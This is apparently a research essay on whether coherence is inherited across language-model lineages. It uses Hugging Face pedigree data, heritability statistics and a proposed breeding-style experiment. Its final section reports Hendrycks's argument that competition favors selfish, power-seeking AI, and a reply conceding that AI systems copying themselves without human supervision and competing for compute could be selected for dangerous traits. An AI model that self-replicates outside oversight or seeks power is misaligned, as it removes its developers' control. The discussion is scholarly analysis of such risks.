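Researchers could draw thousands of parent and offspring models from public records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, many of them listed with the model they came from. Some lineages are almost 40 generations deep.

One study compared the models' short descriptions, which list details such as license, languages and task. Fine-tuned models from the same family had more similar descriptions than models paired at random. But siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings are separated by two sets of errors and a parent and offspring by only one.

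The same comparison would be useful for coherence scores. Suppose that every offspring differs from its parent by a common shift $d$ plus an independent random change with variance $v$. The average squared differences are then

$$\text{parent and offspring: } d^2+v, \qquad \text{two siblings: } 2v$$

If post-training adds ten points to every offspring's score, and each score also varies independently with variance $v = 9$, the expected squared difference is 109 between parent and offspring and 18 between siblings. A smaller difference between siblings than between parent and offspring is therefore a sign that most offspring have changed in the same direction.

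Laufer and colleagues found strongly directed changes. About 15% of offspring had a different license from their parent, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering of licenses, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The listed task changed 23% of the time, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. Offspring also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes favored English.

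These traits describe what developers wrote about their models, not how the models behave. Some of the similarity may come from software that fills in the descriptions, since about 30% of derivative models have documentation containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The study can't show whether coherence is inherited, but its records could supply the pedigree for a study that tests the models themselves.

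However, the records are incomplete. Laufer and colleagues could use only relationships that developers had reported, and they left merged models out of the comparison between relatives. They also treated two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated because each had its own base.

### Confounds in a study of real models

A recipe that parent and offspring share can look like inheritance. For example, one developer's recipe might always produce models with a coherence of about 85, and another's models with a coherence of about 65, whatever the parent. The first developer's parents score 84 and 86, and their offspring both score 85. The second's parents score 64 and 66, and their offspring both score 65. The slope of offspring scores on parent scores is 0.99 across all four pairs but zero within each developer.

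Comparing models only within a developer solves this problem but may discard real inheritance, since different developers' lineages may differ partly because of what their ancestors passed on. Twin studies suggest a better comparison. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually share a home, so geneticists estimate heritability as

$$h^2 = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

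where each $r$ is the correlation between twins. The shared home cancels out if it affects both kinds of twins equally. For language models, researchers could compare pairs with the same recipe and base with pairs that have the same recipe but unrelated bases. If the correlations were 0.85 and 0.60, the base would account for about 0.25 of the variation. There is no need to double the difference, because the second kind of pair shares no weights at all.

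The slope can be low simply because offspring score near the maximum. Suppose that post-training removes three quarters of every parent's shortfall from a perfect score of 100. Parents that score 60 and 80 then have offspring that score 90 and 95. The offspring keep their parents' order perfectly, but the slope is only 0.25. The transformation that Mertens and colleagues used on benchmark scores, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, stretches the scale near its ends and raises the slope to 0.76. If every model scores 100, no transformation can help, and researchers need a harder test.

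Undisclosed parents usually make inheritance look weaker. If the true slope is 0.6 but 30% of the recorded parents are unrelated to their supposed offspring, the measured slope falls to about 0.42. Unreleased models have a similar effect. If coherence passes from each model to the next with a slope of 0.8 and two hidden models separate version 4 from version 5, the slope between the released versions is $0.8^3$, or 0.51. An undisclosed teacher can make supposedly unrelated families more alike, hiding differences that came from descent.

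Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend repeating an analysis on several plausible trees when the true one is uncertain. If the estimate stays much the same, the disputed relationships have little effect on it. They also point out that leaving out the tree amounts to assuming that all the languages are equally related, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

If models have several parents, researchers can replace the tree with separate measures of how much each pair shares through weights, text and recipe:

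$$\text{Cov}(y_i,y_j) = V_W W_{ij} + V_T T_{ij} + V_R R_{ij}$$

The values $W_{ij}$, $T_{ij}$ and $R_{ij}$ measure how closely models $i$ and $j$ are related in three ways, and the analysis estimates how much variance is associated with each. It can handle a student model that has one company's weights and another's training text, but it works only if the three kinds of relationship don't always occur together.

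Finally, a large number of models may contain few independent lineages. If researchers test 200 offspring of four parents, they have 200 offspring scores but only four different parent scores to explain them. The effective sample size is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of offspring, $m$ is the number per parent, and $\rho$ is how strongly siblings' scores correlate for reasons the parent's score doesn't explain. With 50 offspring per parent and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 models provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Counting pairs of siblings makes the imbalance worse, since a parent with 500 offspring contributes 124,750 pairs.

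Ignoring shared ancestry can also exaggerate the link between two traits, such as capability and coherence. *Phylogenetic Approach Reveals That Virus Genotype Largely Determines HIV Set-Point Viral Load* reports that the slope relating the amount of virus in patients' blood to the decline of their immune cells fell by about 60% when the analysis accounted for the viruses' ancestry.

### An experiment that crosses weights, recipe and text

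Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions that records of real models can't fully test. A controlled experiment could show whether models inherit coherence, whether the recipe produces it anew, or whether capable models converge on it.

The researchers would start by pretraining four small models of the same design with different seeds. From each model they would make two parents with the same average preferences, training one to choose consistently and the other to choose circularly, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The two parents would differ in coherence but share almost everything else, including the random effects of their pretraining run.

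Next, they would train offspring from every parent's weights with each of two recipes. One recipe might train the model to have a single consistent character, and the other might reward only correct answers to checkable problems. People, or a model unrelated to any of the parents, would have to write the examples for both recipes so that neither included text from a parent.

Every offspring would also train on an equal amount of text from one of three models: the consistent parent, the circular parent, or the original model before either kind of training. The text would contain no choices between options. With three seeds for each combination, the experiment would need 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 offspring.

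All 144 models would be the same size and receive the same amount of training, and the researchers would check that their capabilities were about equal. They shouldn't discard models to make the groups match, because if incoherence makes models less capable, this would remove the least coherent ones. To test convergence, they would repeat a smaller version of the experiment at two larger model sizes.

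In their pure forms, the explanations make different predictions:

| Change | If coherence is inherited | If the recipe produces it | If capable models converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the circular parent's weights | Coherence falls if weights carry it | Little change | Little change |
| Use the circular parent's text | Coherence falls if text carries it | Little change | Little change |
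| Switch recipes | Little change | Coherence changes for every parent | Little change at equal capability |
| Train more capable models | Differences between lineages remain | Differences between recipes remain | Coherence rises and differences shrink |

The effect of the parent's weights might well depend on the recipe. For example, the weights could make a ten-point difference under the second recipe and a one-point difference under the first. The average of 5.5 points would then describe neither case, and it would be better to conclude that the first recipe removes most of the weights' effect.

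Subliminal learning is much stronger between models from the same pretraining run, so the researchers could also add offspring trained on text from a parent from a different run.

Adding pretraining runs would improve the estimate more than adding seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing 72 offspring of consistent parents with 72 offspring of circular parents gives a standard error of 0.5 points. But the effect of the parent's weights may also differ between pretraining runs. If that effect has a standard deviation of 4 points, four runs give a standard error of at least 2 points, however many seeds the researchers use.

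The researchers could calculate a slope by dividing the difference between the offspring by the difference between the parents. If the two kinds of parent were 30 points apart and their offspring were six points apart, the slope would be 6/30, or 0.2. Neither a common trend nor a shared recipe could have inflated it. The slope would not directly be a heritability, because the researchers would have chosen how much the parents differ. To convert it into a heritability for real models, they would also need to know how much coherence varies among parents in use.

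Fingerprints, shared errors and preference profiles would help to interpret these results, though none of them measures coherence. Fingerprints could show whether the students had absorbed anything from the text. If students of the circular parent didn't acquire its characteristic words, their failure to acquire its incoherence would be less informative. Shared errors could show whether a student had acquired specific falsehoods from its parent. If their preference profiles contained the same circular choices, that would suggest the student had copied particular contradictions.

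Comparing preference profiles can help avoid the most likely misinterpretation, which is to conclude that an offspring inherited coherence when it became more coherent only by copying its parent's choices. If the offspring also became more coherent on new options, without its preferences there moving closer to the parent's, it would have acquired something more general than a list of choices. In studies of existing models, fingerprints could also suggest missing parents.

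### What heritability would mean for selection

Heritability also affects how coherence might change as developers choose which models to build on. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and parents and offspring are similar in how much they contribute to later generations. For coherence to evolve this way, it must vary between models, affect which models become parents, and be passed on to their offspring. A heritability estimate addresses only the last requirement.

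Breeders predict the effect of selection with the equation

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents are above the average of all the candidates, and $R$ is how far selection raises the next generation's average. Suppose that a developer's candidate models have an average coherence of 70 and the ones it builds on average 78, so $S$ is 8. With the adjusted slope of 0.13 from the three-family example, selection would raise the next generation by about one point. With the misleading slope of 1.01, the developer would expect about eight.

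If coherent models do better at long tasks and the developer keeps the best performers, $S$ will be positive even if nobody measures coherence or deliberately selects for it. The equation also assumes that conditions stay the same from one generation to the next.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that competition will therefore favor selfish systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that development can meet the conditions but reject his conclusion. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that foresight makes it less so. Engineers can predict some effects of a change, copy ideas from competitors, and redesign a system from scratch. They also decide which systems to keep. Dog breeders have produced both obedient and aggressive animals, depending on what they wanted.

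Deliberate choice of parents doesn't make the breeder's equation useless, since animal and plant breeders choose parents too. Deliberate redesign is a greater problem because it adds a change that the equation leaves out:

$$\text{total change} = h^2 S + D$$

Here $D$ is the average effect of changes to the recipe. If selection adds one point of coherence and a new recipe adds ten, heritability explains little of the improvement. Laufer and colleagues found directed changes among models on Hugging Face, which shows that offspring can change in a consistent direction without selection among parents, though those changes were in licenses, languages and tasks, not coherence.

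Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's warning, that selection could become much more Darwinian and favor dangerous traits if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing resources. Even then, selection would need variation. A system that made only perfect copies of itself would pass on its coherence completely, but selection among those copies could not make them more coherent.
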